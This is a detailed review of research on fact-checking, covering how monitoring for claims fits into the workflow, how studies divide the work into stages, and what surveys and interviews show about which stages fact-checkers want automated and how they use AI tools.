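# Automating the monitoring stage of fact-checking: whether it is feasible, and which stages fact-checkers want automated

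## What do fact-checkers do, and which part of it is monitoring?

Fact-checkers test claims that people have made in public, such as a politician's statistic or a viral post about a vaccine, and publish the results. Fact-checking also refers to an older job at newspapers and magazines, where staff check their colleagues' articles before publication. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025), based on interviews with ten professionals from five continents, calls the public kind external fact-checking and the in-house kind internal. Internal fact-checkers get articles from an editor, but external fact-checkers have to search the day's speeches, broadcasts and posts for claims to check. This search is called monitoring.

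Fact-checking is a small profession. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) lists 437 fact-checking projects active on 1 June 2026, operating in 116 countries and 70 languages. Ryan counted them for the Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre at Duke University that has kept a tally since 2014. The number of active projects was about 180 at the end of 2016 and peaked at 464 in 2024. In 2025, ten projects opened and more than thirty stopped. The Washington Post also dropped its Fact Checker column that year after almost twenty years, when its author took a buyout.

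Most of these teams are small. The International Fact-Checking Network, the profession's main accrediting body, surveyed its signatories (the organisations it has accepted under its code of principles) in February 2026, and 141 of them answered, from 71 countries. According to the network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees and 35.5% had five or fewer. Six in ten were nonprofits, three-quarters had budgets under $500,000, and 38.3% had cut staff during the year. Signatories must disclose their funding and methods and document each check so that others can repeat it. Teams too small to manage that paperwork are probably missing from the survey, so the typical team may be smaller still. The respondents make up 77.5% of the signatories, which puts the number of accredited organisations at about 180, well under half of Duke's count, though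 the two bodies count in different ways. In a team of five, the person who watches the news usually also does the checking, so monitoring leaves less time for checking.

### From a radio interview to a published check

To illustrate what fact-checkers do, suppose a housing minister tells a radio interviewer that half of all homes sold last year went to first-time buyers.

Monitoring, in the narrow sense, means watching media and platforms for content that may contain claims needing a check, before anyone decides which ones to check. At Full Fact, an independent British fact-checking organisation, one member of staff follows senior politicians from studio to studio each morning, and colleagues on a rota go through newspapers, websites and social media (Full Fact, 2025). In the invented case, the person on the morning shift writes down the sentence, the speaker and the programme, and adds the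 note to a shared list with a dozen others. Some of those will turn out to be opinions, which nobody can check.

A team that works mainly on social media spends the same hours differently. Full Fact's *The challenges of online fact checking* (2020), which draws on interviews with people at 19 organisations, sketches such a morning. A fact-checker scrolls through hundreds of items in the queue that Facebook supplies to its fact-checking partners, reads what the public has sent in, looks at what spread overnight, searches Twitter and Facebook by hand for the day's news, then checks the private groups she has joined.

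The team then chooses which claims to check. Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues (2023), in *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support*, interviewed eight people at Full Fact and a large British news organisation, and found that each team makes these decisions together at the start of the day. Full Fact's editor described asking how widely people had shared a claim, who made it, whether it ran on the front page or page 36, and how much harm it could do. An editor at the news organisation asked about spread, severity and amplification, which is the risk that publishing a check will bring the claim to people who would not otherwise have seen it. The minister's sentence does little direct harm, but the team selects it because a prominent speaker said it on national radio and will probably say it again.

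Choosing which claims to check takes a good deal of judgement. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact checking what matters*, sets out a model that fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried since 2024. The fact-checker asks whether people who believed the claim would have a substantively false picture of events, whether enough people believe it to cause a particular harm, and whether those people have the means and the motive to act. How many believers are enough depends on the harm. One was enough for the attack on a Washington pizza restaurant after the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory of 2016, whereas swaying an election takes thousands. Cunliffe-Jones concedes that it is hard to get different people to apply the model consistently. Many teams choose claims less formally. Hrckova, Moro and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomation, not Automation*, interviewed nine fact-checkers at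 five Slovak, Czech and Polish organisations, none of which had general guidelines for choosing claims.

Fact-checkers keep track of claims they initially pass over. One told Procter and colleagues about an article on ivermectin, a drug that anti-vaccine groups promoted during the pandemic. The article had been in preparation for months before people began rushing to buy the drug and the team judged the potential harm high enough to prioritize it. Monitoring therefore overlaps with choosing what to check, and a team may reassess the same claim several times.

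Before checking a claim, a fact-checker should find out whether someone has already checked it. They search the team's own archive, then the sites of other organisations, and perhaps ask colleagues abroad. One person interviewed by Hrckova and colleagues called this the most cumbersome part of the job, since most relevant checks came from other countries and other languages. Remembering earlier work can also help. When television presenters said that 90% of COVID patients in hospital were unvaccinated, a fact-checker in the study by Procter and colleagues knew at once that the figure was wrong, having recently written about the subject. The real share was about 36%. In the invented case, the archive holds a check from the previous year on an opposition politician who made much the same statement as the housing minister.

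The fact-checker uses that old article to find the right table at the national statistics office, but she needs the new figures. She downloads them and finds that first-time buyers account for half of the homes bought with a mortgage and about a third of all sales. She rings the ministry to ask which of the two the minister meant. The fact-checkers who spoke to Warren and colleagues insisted on primary sources of this kind, and one avoided news articles because journalists add their own interpretation. Procter and colleagues found that Full Fact often based checks on documents alone, while the news organisation always sought out an expert to protect its reputation for impartiality.

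The verdict is the published judgement on the claim. Here it is hard to choose between "false" and "misleading", because the minister's number is real but describes a different group. Several colleagues will help decide. At one Polish organisation in the study by Warren and colleagues, the whole team has to agree before an article is published. Some organisations have stopped using labels such as "half-true" and instead write a sentence or two stating which part of the claim is true.

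After an editor has read the article, the team publishes it on its website and then on social media, and may ask the ministry for a correction. The team may also look for other versions of the sentence, such as in a headline or a party's video. One fact-checker told Hrckova and colleagues that searching for other versions, on Facebook and elsewhere, took about half of the team's time. Fact-checkers do not publish the results of all their investigations, according to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), and the claims they investigate are not a random sample of what people say in public.

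### Where researchers draw the lines

Researchers need an exact boundary between monitoring and selection because they sort fact-checkers' answers by stage, though newsrooms don't need one. Researchers have divided the same work into stages in several ways.

In *Fact Checking* (2014), Vlachos and Riedel, computer scientists at University College London, wanted to turn fact-checking into a task for software. They split it into extracting the statements to check, constructing questions, obtaining answers and reaching a verdict. Monitoring is not one of their stages because journalists had already found and chosen the statements in their dataset. They started from 221 statements that Channel 4's fact-checking blog and the American site PolitiFact had checked, and kept the 106 that a system could assess objectively.

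Full Fact had to find its own claims, so monitoring came first. *The State of Automated Factchecking* (Babakar and Moy, 2016), written for Full Fact, lists four stages: monitor, spot claims, check claims, and create and publish. "Monitor" there means getting the words out of newspapers, broadcasts, parliamentary debates and social media and into a form that software can process. Four years later, Full Fact's study of online fact-checking had three stages, with monitoring and selection together in the first. Hrckova and colleagues separated the two again and added a stage for communication and avoiding duplicate work, which gave them five. Warren and colleagues used four stages, starting with choosing claims, and their chart of where AI tools fit puts social media monitoring beside the filtering and prioritising of claims.

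| Scheme | Year | Stages | Where monitoring falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vlachos and Riedel | 2014 | Extract statements; construct questions; obtain answers; reach a verdict | Nowhere |
| Babakar and Moy | 2016 | Monitor; spot claims; check claims; create and publish | A stage of its own, limited to capturing content |
| Full Fact | 2020 | Monitoring and selection; researching, writing and reviewing; publication and distribution | In one stage with selection |
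| Hrckova and colleagues | 2022 | Monitoring; selection; communication and avoiding duplication; verification; dissemination | A stage of its own, before selection |
| Warren and colleagues | 2025 | Choose claims; search for evidence; assign a verdict; write and communicate | Inside the choosing of claims |

Even a single study can use two schemes. *Report on the user needs of fact-checkers* (Dierickx, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2022), with 19 interviews, mostly in the Nordic countries, introduces manual fact-checking with the four stages of Vlachos and Riedel, then in the next sentence lists fact-checkers' primary tasks as monitoring media and capturing content, detecting claims, checking them and publishing.

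These boundaries can decide the outcome of a survey. Suppose twenty fact-checkers each name the stage where they most want help, and six say watching, five say choosing and nine say finding evidence. Finding evidence comes first if watching and choosing are counted separately, but monitoring comes first, eleven to nine, if it includes both.

Existing tools can also belong to either monitoring or selection. ClaimBuster, for example, picks out the sentences in a transcript that look worth checking. Full Fact listed it in 2020 among the ways of finding claims, while Hrckova and colleagues discuss it under selection. A fact-checker who asked for more software like it would be counted as wanting help with monitoring in one study and with selection in the other.

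The same shift in meaning affects a remark that recurs in this literature. Full Fact wrote in 2020 that monitoring was "widely seen as the hardest part of the process", at the start of a chapter that covered monitoring and selection together. The chapter described the difficulty of catching the most harmful content without being overwhelmed by possible claims, and a large part of that difficulty is choosing among them. Hrckova and colleagues cite the remark in support of a monitoring stage that excludes selection. It may well be true of that narrower stage, but Full Fact's interviews are weak evidence for that.

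### What "automate" can mean

The meaning of "automate" is no more settled than that of "monitoring". Under full automation, software completes a stage without human involvement. In 2016, Babakar and Moy envisaged this for the whole process and hoped to put a fully automated system into use within a year. It had four components: one to monitor public debate and recognise claims that Full Fact had already checked, one to test statistical claims, one to track how often and where a claim recurred, and one to add verdicts to the subtitles of live television. Together they would find statistical claims, check them and publish the results. Even so, Babakar and Moy thought a machine that could replace everything human fact-checkers do was a very long way off.

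By 2020 Full Fact was advising developers to avoid the phrase "automated fact checking". Many fact-checkers took it to mean a misguided attempt to mechanise human judgements, such as weighing the credibility of evidence or recognising satire.

Assistance is more modest. Software prepares work and a person decides what to do with it. Full Fact's account of its routine in 2025 fits this description. Its AI tools go through transcripts of some television, radio and podcasts, and are especially useful for finding repeats of claims the team has already checked. But staff still keep up the morning watch and the rota, and still call the search labour-intensive.

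Hrckova and colleagues argue for a third arrangement, in which machines do the routine work and people make the judgements. They call it autonomation, a word from Toyota's factories that blends "autonomous" and "automation". Unlike with ordinary assistance, people don't have to keep checking that the machine is running properly, though they can quickly correct its mistakes. They call a system "automatic" if it runs without human intervention, and "automated" if technology controls it but it still needs human input or supervision.

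If monitoring of the housing minister's radio interview were fully automated, software would transcribe it, mark the sentence and add it to the day's list, and no person would hear the programme or check what the software passed over. With assistance, the person on the morning shift reads the software's suggestions, decides which to put on the list, and may well still listen to the radio. With autonomation, nobody reviews each suggestion as it arrives, but a fact-checker steps in to correct a garbled name or add a station that the software does not cover. The arrangements also differ in how they go wrong. A sentence marked by mistake wastes a few seconds of somebody's time, but if the software misses the minister's sentence, nobody will know unless a person was also listening.

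How much a team gives up by automating monitoring also depends on where monitoring ends. If it ends with finding content, full automation fills the shared list, and the editors still hold their morning meeting to choose what to check. If it includes selection, the software also replaces that meeting, where editors argue about harm, reach and whether a check would only spread the claim further.

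## Which stages do fact-checkers most want automated?

Fact-checkers mostly ask for help with finding claims and finding evidence. Researchers often write that fact-checkers are most willing to hand over monitoring, but the evidence for that ranking is weak. In the main studies, listed below, researchers asked fact-checkers which tasks were repetitive, which took longest or which tools would be useful, but did not ask them to rank the stages, so readers have to infer the preference from the answers.

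| Study | When | Who took part | Question closest to "what do you want automated?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact, interviews | February–March 2020 | 19 teams at 18 organisations | What they thought of automated fact-checking and wanted from technology |
| Full Fact, survey | May 2020 | 47 respondents to this question | Which of several technologies would be most useful |
| Hrckova and colleagues, interviews | December 2021–February 2022 | Nine people at five organisations | Which repetitive work software could take over |
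| Dierickx and colleagues, interviews | January–April 2022 | 19 people, 14 of them in Nordic countries | Which activities were most repetitive, and which took most time |
| Hrckova and colleagues, survey | March–May 2022 | 24 people at 21 organisations | How often each of 13 tasks came up, and how much help they needed with it |

Later papers usually say that Full Fact interviewed people at 19 organisations, and Full Fact refers to nineteen fact-checkers. The list in its report has 19 entries, but two are Africa Check offices, in South Africa and Senegal, so it covers 18 organisations, including Full Fact itself. Facebook, which supplies some of the tools the interviewees discussed, paid for the study.

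The Nordic interviews were part of NORDIS, an EU-funded consortium of researchers and fact-checkers in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden that also builds verification tools. The researchers chose the interviewees mainly from the consortium's member organisations, so many of them were in effect telling toolmakers what to make.

### Monitoring as the dull part of the job

Full Fact's interviewees spoke at length about how tedious monitoring is. Many who worked with Facebook found its queue cluttered, and one described more than a thousand items in it. Another said that about 30% of the claims in the queue were checkable, up from none a year earlier. Some regularly watched eight-minute videos to find out whether they contained a claim. PolitiFact spent up to a day a week building lists of pages to follow in CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool for tracking public posts. Full Fact thought better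 technology could save highly skilled researchers a lot of time.

Dierickx and colleagues asked their interviewees which activities were the most repetitive and which took the most time. They wrote in their 2022 report that people associated monitoring and claim detection, and in some cases writing, with the most boring tasks. *Journalism and Fact-Checking Technologies* (Dierickx and Lindén, 2023), the journal version of the study, identifies by code who gave which answer. Seven people named monitoring social media for claims, three named searching for relevant and reliable sources, two named verifying videos, two named writing, and one each named reading long reports and reading readers' comments. A Norwegian fact-checker said, "Finding claims. It's really boring. I just want to work."

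Monitoring's seven-to-three lead is the closest any of these interview studies comes to a count by stage, but it is a small lead in a small group. Dierickx and Lindén list 18 interviewees in their table and 17 in their abstract. Seven of the 18 were Norwegian, and Faktisk was the only Norwegian organisation in the study, so three of the seven votes for monitoring came from one office. The 2022 report lists the same date and the same length, to the second, for the three Finnish interviews, which suggests a single conversation in which colleagues heard each other's answers. Dierickx and Lindén also merged the answers to two questions, so somebody who found monitoring dull but quick counts the same as somebody who found it interesting but slow.

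People can also find a task boring without wanting software to take it over. According to the article's participant codes, the Norwegian who called finding claims boring also said, "I love my job. Don't make it too automated." Hrckova and colleagues interviewed a Central European fact-checker who went through notorious sources of misinformation every morning over coffee, using CrowdTangle lists of up to about 800 pages, and who already considered this automated monitoring.

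### The tools that fact-checkers ask for

Requests for tools are better evidence of what people want than complaints are. The Nordic interviewees asked for four kinds:

- tools for monitoring social networks, especially TikTok, Telegram and YouTube;
- tools for monitoring political debates on radio and television;
- tools that detect and collect claims on social networks, radio and television, possibly with links to checks already published; and
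- tools for verifying content in context, especially videos.

The last of these is for checking claims, and the others are for finding them. Dierickx and colleagues don't say how many people asked for each kind, so some of the requests may have come from one or two people.

Dierickx and Lindén's interviewees wanted a platform that would watch several social networks at once and alert them when a claim went viral in their own country. At least some of them wanted it because it would leave more time for verification.

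Full Fact's survey came closer to measuring demand. Full Fact drew up a list of technologies from the interviews, and 47 survey respondents said which would be most useful to their organisation. The most popular was a tool that identifies claims and shows how widely they are spreading. This would help with selection as much as with monitoring, because teams use figures on spread mainly to decide which claims to check.

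In the survey, 49% of respondents said a YouTube equivalent of CrowdTangle would be useful, and 40% said the same of data on what people in their country were searching for on YouTube. Fewer, 27%, were interested in a database of checks on claims that cross borders, with built-in translation. Interviewees had not treated claims from abroad as their most pressing monitoring problem.

Full Fact used its interviews to describe an ideal monitoring tool, which it called perhaps unrealistic. The tool would identify claims in many languages and alphabets, search images and video, transcribe speech, and work across Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and YouTube. It would also track accounts that had spread false claims before and predict how far a new post would travel.

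Teams did not all want the same kind of monitoring tool. Africa Check's office in Senegal thought software that spots claims would be very useful, and pointed to the Washington Post's huge tally of Donald Trump's statements, which it could never match by hand. Teyit, a Turkish organisation that works mainly on social media, had little use for software that finds political claims in text, but would have been interested in a version that detected photos and videos.

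The tools fact-checkers had built or were building are another sign of what they wanted. Full Fact described 15 technology projects, most of them run by fact-checking organisations. Ten were for identifying claims, collecting tips from readers or following search trends, three were for research, and two were for publishing and distributing checks. Full Fact warned that the list was incomplete. The ten-to-three split between finding claims and researching them may also reflect which tools were feasible in 2020 more than which ones people most wanted. Full Fact's own prototype for checking simple statistical claims worked in only a small fraction of cases, while its claim-detection tool was already in use at Africa Check, where it had found claims that staff would otherwise have missed.

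### The work they would rather keep

Fact-checkers were much less keen to automate research. Full Fact's interviewees regarded it as a distant prospect, because tracking down evidence takes judgement and creative thinking. Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, said its own staff struggled with records on microfilm. Others said software could only be as good as their country's official data, which in Iran, for example, was often in PDFs or photographs of pages. All the interviewees agreed that machines would not replace human fact-checkers any time soon.

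The Nordic interviewees took a similar view. A Norwegian told Dierickx and Lindén that the most time-consuming activities were poorly suited to automation because they involved finding the right sources. This interviewee was judging what software can do, and might well have welcomed a tool that found sources reliably.

Hrckova and colleagues separate the search for evidence from the judgement that follows it. Their interviewees enjoyed deciding whether a claim was true and did not regard it as a problem, and the researchers saw no urgency in building tools to do it. But fact-checkers often had to watch hours of video to find out whether a politician had really said something, frequently without any result. Most of the Central Europeans wanted searchable transcripts in their own languages. A survey that combines searching and judging in one "verification" stage may therefore make fact-checkers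 seem reluctant to automate searching, which many of them would gladly give up.

Other studies also found needs beyond monitoring. In *True or False*, Micallef, Armacost and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 fact-checkers in 19 countries about their motives and why they made little use of computational tools. According to Hrckova and colleagues' summary, these fact-checkers complained, as the Central Europeans did, that CrowdTangle put too much weight on virality, and they found ordinary web search inadequate for finding evidence. Micallef and colleagues recommended tools that fact-checkers could personalise and use across several platforms, including for tips from the public.

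Juneja and Mitra (2022), in *Human and Technological Infrastructures of Fact-checking*, interviewed 26 people from 16 fact-checking organisations. Hrckova and colleagues cite them, together with Full Fact, for the view that monitoring is the hardest part of the process. But fact-checkers may still want to keep a hard task, as their enjoyment of difficult verdicts suggests. Juneja and Mitra criticised toolmakers who treated fact-checking as a purely technical problem and ignored its social setting. They also distinguished short-term work on individual claims from long-term advocacy. A team that spends its time on advocacy presumably has less use for a daily feed of new claims.

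In *Human-centered NLP Fact-checking*, Liu, Das and colleagues (2024) held design sessions in which 22 professional fact-checkers, working with designers and language technology researchers, came up with eleven ideas for tools. The ideas went well beyond monitoring. They included help with searching for information, processing it and writing, as well as ways to prepare for future misinformation and to watch for the fact-checkers' own biases. Because the aim was to collect new ideas, the sessions provide little evidence about which stage fact-checkers would automate first.

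### A score for each problem

To measure how much help fact-checkers needed with particular tasks, Hrckova and colleagues drew up a list of 13 problems from their interviews and sent a questionnaire to fact-checkers across Europe. The 24 people who replied came from 20 countries. The researchers estimate that they represented about 62% of the active European signatories of the International Fact-Checking Network, which is good coverage of a small profession despite the small sample.

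Respondents gave two answers for each problem. They said how often it came up, on a scale that the researchers scored from 1 (never) to 6 (several times a day). They also rated its difficulty from 1, "No problem, I like to do it", to 5, a big problem with which they really needed help. The researchers found the median of each set of answers, which is the middle answer when all of them are in order, and multiplied the two medians:

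C = median frequency × median difficulty

The result, which they call an importance coefficient, runs from 1 to 30.

Two different tasks can get the same score. Suppose the median respondent sifts through suspicious posts about once a day, which counts as 5, and rates the difficulty at 4. The score is 5 × 4 = 20. If the median respondent searches parliamentary video for a politician's exact words about once a week, which counts as 4, and rates the difficulty at the maximum of 5, that task also scores 20.

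These two tasks need different software and may take very different amounts of time. Sifting for twenty minutes a day would add up to an hour and forty minutes over a five-day week, while a single video search could take a whole afternoon. The formula doesn't account for how long a task takes. It also gives a daily task only a quarter more points for frequency than a weekly one, although the daily task comes up five times as often in a working week.

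According to Hrckova and colleagues, the biggest problems were in monitoring and verification. Respondents had more potentially false content than they could handle and wanted a better way to filter it than by virality. They also had trouble finding evidence, especially in official documents, statistics and videos. Tools to find other versions of claims they had already checked would be valuable too.

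In the survey, filtering and alerts about messaging apps were more urgent than the nine Central European interviewees had suggested, while coordinating with other organisations and analysing the impact of published checks were less urgent. The scores varied somewhat with region, language and the size of the organisation. Hrckova and colleagues, who went furthest in measuring the need for help, conclude that monitoring is one of the most time-consuming and difficult parts of fact-checking, but that the biggest problems relate to searching for evidence.

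### How far to trust the scores

I would not lean hard on that order either, because much of it depends on how the researchers built the questionnaire.

The researchers chose the 13 problems partly by whether software could feasibly solve them with the technology and resources available, so a task that fact-checkers hated could be left off the list if it seemed too hard to automate. The scores rank problems that the researchers already considered suitable for a tool. Respondents also had no chance to rate ringing experts, reaching a verdict or writing the article.

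The list is also uneven. Five of the 13 problems involve finding evidence or examining images:

- finding sources of evidence in general;
- finding evidence inside videos;
- finding viewers' comments that debunk a video;
- searching for low-resolution images; and
- spotting manipulated images.

Only two entries clearly involve monitoring: filtering material from monitored outlets and getting alerts about messaging apps. Another, picking out the factual claims in an article, is claim detection. The other five concern coordination, searching existing checks, finding other versions of a claim, measuring impact and making checks easier to find online. Verification had more entries, so it had more chances of a high score.

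Even the question about filtering concerns work done after most of the watching is over. Its example is a fact-checker who has too many results from a tool like CrowdTangle and wants to see only the suspicious or important ones. Under the narrow definition of monitoring, part of this filtering counts as selection. Nobody asked respondents how much they minded listening to the radio or reading the newspapers.

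The lowest point on the difficulty scale is about enjoyment, the highest is about needing help, and the question asks both how seriously people suffer from the task and whether they would like technical support. There is therefore no obvious answer for someone who finds a task hard but enjoys it, or for someone who finds it easy but would be glad never to do it again, as several people in the Nordic study seem to have felt about monitoring. A high rating also does not show that the respondent trusts software with the task. One fact-checker in the European study found it hard to believe that a machine could recognise misinterpreted studies or statistics.

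The questions about frequency also don't all measure the same thing. Respondents said how often they *do* need to filter content by hand, which is a habit they can recall, but how often they *would* need alerts from messaging apps, which is a guess about a service most of them didn't have. The difficulty questions begin "If it was the case", so people could rate a task they had never performed.

Because the researchers took the medians for frequency and difficulty separately, a task can score highly even if few people find it both frequent and difficult. For example, one respondent might do a task several times a day and like it (6 for frequency, 1 for difficulty), another might never do it but would dread it (1 and 5), and a third might do it daily and find it fairly difficult (5 and 4). The median frequency is 5 and the median difficulty is 4, so the task scores 20, but the three respondents'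 individual scores are 6, 5 and 20, with a median of 6. With 24 respondents, a couple of changed answers could also shift a median by a full point. If a task has a frequency of 5, moving its difficulty from 4 to 5 raises the score from 20 to 25, which could easily change its rank.

The wording probably also pushed up all the ratings, though it might not have affected their order much. The introduction told respondents that the list contained the most serious problems from the interviews, and that their answers could help AI researchers develop better solutions. Most questions included an example of a struggling fact-checker.

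A survey by Hrckova and colleagues provides some further evidence of interest in automated monitoring. They report that respondents frequently mentioned two ideas for tools, one to monitor trending claims and topics on YouTube and one to collect and prioritise tips that readers send through WhatsApp. Ten of the 24 respondents chose each idea. However, the questionnaire listed both as options, next to a box for people's own suggestions, so this is weaker evidence than if ten people had thought of the same tool unprompted.

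### Where the usual answer comes from

Hrckova and colleagues cite the Nordic report by Dierickx and colleagues for similar claims about two different stages. They state that monitoring is the part of the process that fact-checkers are "the most open to autonomating". In the next part of their paper, on selection, they state that checking whether a claim is verifiable is among the tasks fact-checkers are most open to automating.

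The Nordic report contains no such ranking in its main text or annexes. The interview guide in the first annex has 29 questions. Two ask about the most repetitive and most time-consuming activities, and one asks whether the person uses fully automated fact-checking tools. None asks which tasks the person would like to automate, or would be willing to. The other annexes list the interviews, describe the academic papers reviewed, and count the tools that people used.

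Several passages in the report could still lead a reader to that conclusion. Dierickx and colleagues found that monitoring and claim detection were among the most boring tasks, and they met no opposition to automating boring work. They also write that people in Norway saw a need to automate some parts of the job, especially claim collection. In one of the report's four sketches of typical fact-checkers, "Jane" and her team see little potential for automation, except maybe in monitoring claims. However, Jane is a composite of several interviewees, and her team's opinion is not a finding about the whole group. These passages make it reasonable to say that the interviewees were open to automating monitoring, but the report does not support the word "most".

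The journal version comes a little closer. In it, Dierickx and Lindén write that claim monitoring, prioritisation and collection are the main aspects that could be more automated before verification begins. Monitoring is only one of the three activities listed, and prioritisation is part of selection. The sentence covers only the work before verification, but Dierickx and Lindén also say that finding the right source cannot be automated, so they clearly saw more scope for automation in the early stages. This is again a judgement of what software could do, and they don't rank what people wanted.

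The best support I know of for the usual answer, monitoring, is in Full Fact's 2020 report, which Hrckova and colleagues do not cite at that point. Full Fact wrote that fact-checkers "seem to see automation and technology fitting better into the monitoring aspect" than into research, publication and distribution. This compares the stages and draws on teams from six regions of the world, but it is an impression, as "seem" suggests, with no count to support it. It does not compare monitoring with selection, because Full Fact treated them as one stage.

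Full Fact's sentence is about where technology fits, and there are good reasons to think it fits monitoring better than research. There is plenty of material to monitor, a person can quickly discard a bad suggestion, and the fact-checker still decides the verdict. A fact-checker could agree with all of this and still say the most valuable tool would find the right table in a government archive. When Hrckova and colleagues asked people about problems rather than about where software would fit, the search for evidence came out at least as high as monitoring.

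All the fieldwork in the table also predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. CrowdTangle, which 12 of the 17 practitioners in the Nordic study used, closed in August 2024. Dierickx and Lindén noted that their interviews took place before the breakthrough of generative AI, and thought a new study might find quite different problems.

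## What do fact-checkers hand to AI today, and what do they keep?

Fact-checkers now use AI at every stage of their work, but they keep the verdict. It is hard to say whether they use it more for monitoring than for other stages, because the largest surveys did not cover this. Earlier studies suggested that fact-checkers wanted help finding claims and evidence, while newer ones mostly record how organisations use the tools they have.

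### Three surveys of organisations

The International Fact-Checking Network has asked its signatories about AI three years running. In the February 2026 round, 137 of the 141 respondents answered the questions on AI. Of those, 53.3% said they had built AI tools into their workflows, and another 27.7% had tested tools without adopting them. 77.4% said they used AI for research or information gathering, 55.5% for translation, 37.2% for producing images, video or audio, and 30.7% for writing or editing, while 5.1% said they used no AI.

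More organisations used AI for research (106) than said they had built AI into their workflows (73). So at least 33 use it for research without considering it part of their routine, perhaps because someone occasionally asks a chatbot a question. The survey counts organisations, not people, so a team where one person in ten uses AI counts the same as a team where everyone does.

The International Fact-Checking Network's two earlier surveys, *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2023* (2024) and *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2024* (2025), look comparable at first sight.

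| Fieldwork | Organisations | Use AI for research | Use no AI | Expected role of AI over the next three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 137 | 55%, "early research" with generative AI | Not reported | 69% limited |
| January–February 2025 | 141 | 53.6%, "preliminary research" | 20% | 66.9% supporting, 22.6% limited, 12.9% leading, 7.3% none |
| February 2026 | 141 | 77.4%, "research or information gathering" | 5.1% | 73% supporting, 5.8% leading |

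The network changed its survey wording between rounds, which may explain part of the jump from 53.6% using AI for "preliminary research" to 77.4% using it for "information gathering", a broader category. In the 2025 survey, 14.3% used AI for "drafting reports", and a year later 30.7% used it for "writing or editing", but editing includes fixing grammar. The fall in the share using no AI, from 20% to 5.1%, is better evidence that use has spread.

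The answers about AI's future role also need careful reading. In the 2025 survey they add up to almost 110%, so some respondents must have given more than one. The share who expected AI to lead fell from 12.9% in that survey to 5.8% in February 2026, though some of the drop may come from the way the network collected the answers. Still, only eight of the 137 organisations that answered in 2026 expected AI to lead, even though nearly all of them were using it.

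None of the three surveys listed monitoring as an answer option. A team that uses software to pick claims out of radio transcripts might tick "research or information gathering", or perhaps "other", which 14.6% chose in 2026. A team that asks a chatbot for background on a claim it has already chosen would also tick research. The 77.4% that chose research could therefore include many organisations that automate some monitoring, or very few.

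The AI tools fact-checkers use are also a poor guide to the ones they want. In 2026, 48.9% of organisations named high costs as a barrier to using AI, 44.5% a shortage of reliable tools and 36.5% poor support for languages other than English. A general-purpose chatbot is cheap and translates well without setup, whereas monitoring broadcasts requires recordings, transcription and usually a specialist subscription. A Nigerian journalist told Warren and colleagues that his organisation could not afford the premium versions of tools that detect claims in live debates. His team might want such a tool more than any other, yet report in a survey that it uses AI only for research.

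Only about a quarter of Full Fact's respondents in 2020 were interested in a translated database of foreign fact-checks. Six years later, more than half of the network's respondents were translating with AI. The two surveys asked different questions, but fact-checkers evidently adopted a good, cheap tool for a task that few had ranked as a top priority.

### What they use it for, stage by stage

Interviews, which cover far fewer people in more detail, show that some fact-checkers already hand over part of the monitoring. For *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking*, Wolfe and Mitra (2024) interviewed 38 people at 29 organisations in 19 countries between October 2023 and January 2024. One interviewee had ChatGPT read the past day's top 200 headlines from sites known for misinformation, summarise the main narratives and list the people and places named. The result arrived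 by email every six hours. The recipient could check the summary against the headlines, but would have to read all 200 to find out what it had left out.

Wolfe and Mitra sorted such uses into "in use", "in progress" and "envisioned". Where organisations differed on a use, the paper recorded the most advanced status, so "in use" can mean that only one organisation does it. The list shows what was possible at the time but is a poor guide to what was common.

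Warren and colleagues, who held ten interviews in June and July 2024, report that six people used AI tools to monitor social media for claims, although they list participant codes for only five. These users were generally positive about the tools, which found claims faster, reduced the number of channels they had to watch themselves and turned up some claims they would otherwise have missed. Mistakes did not bother them much, because they could use several tools and discard bad suggestions. Most had little interest in how the software worked. The Nigerian journalist, who had watched Full Fact's debate tool in use, thought it flagged superlatives such as "highest" and "lowest", and sentences with figures in them.

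A larger regional study, *Mapping AI uses and perceptions in fact-checking organisations in Mediterranean Europe* (Cuartielles, 2026), draws on interviews with 20 people at 19 organisations in five countries between May and July 2024. The organisations used AI most in the first phase of their work, which the study calls gathering, monitoring and detection. However, this phase includes searching for the origin of a photograph and testing whether an image is synthetic, which are ways of checking content that somebody has already found. Sixteen of the 19 organisations listed a tool in the first phase, but only eight listed one that watches media, follows trends or collects claims from the public.

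The most recent interviews, held between May and September 2025, were with 29 fact-checkers from 28 organisations that operate in 41 countries. Two papers by Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) use them, *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* and *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, so the two count as one study. The second paper examines what fact-checkers think of crowd-written corrections. The interviewees used AI to transcribe, summarise, gather evidence and find claims that somebody had already checked. Some just typed questions into a chatbot, while others worked at organisations that had built their own systems or offered the public a chatbot.

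Only people who already used generative AI in their work could take part, so the study doesn't show how many fact-checkers use it. Some interviewees also monitored without AI by following Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X, to see which topics were gaining attention and to pick up early leads.

At a German conference in 2026, researchers presented a study that treats monitoring as a stage of its own. Susanne Fengler, in *Fact-checking: between efficiency and control* (2026), describes the panel, whose speakers included Regina Cazzamatta of LUT University in Finland. The study followed AI through monitoring, research, production and distribution, and found it in all four:

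- in monitoring, AI detected claims, transcribed public statements and translated them;
- in research, it summarised long documents and assisted with verification;
- in production, it wrote summaries and adapted articles for different platforms; and
- in distribution, it helped to deliver corrections to people who had seen the original falsehood.

Fengler's account does not give the number of interviews or the number of people who used AI in each phase, so it does not show whether AI use is more common in monitoring than in the other phases.

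Fact-checkers had better results using AI for research when they supplied the documents themselves. Six of the ten people interviewed by Warren and colleagues described bad experiences asking ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot for evidence. A Ukrainian journalist's team tested ChatGPT with questions about public figures in her country and got wrong answers. A Polish director, by contrast, uploaded large files and asked questions about their contents. Another approach was to have AI write the search queries and a person read the results. One of Wolfe and Mitra's interviewees had trained a version of GPT-3.5 to write Google queries, often in languages the fact-checker did not speak, a task that would otherwise have taken hours.

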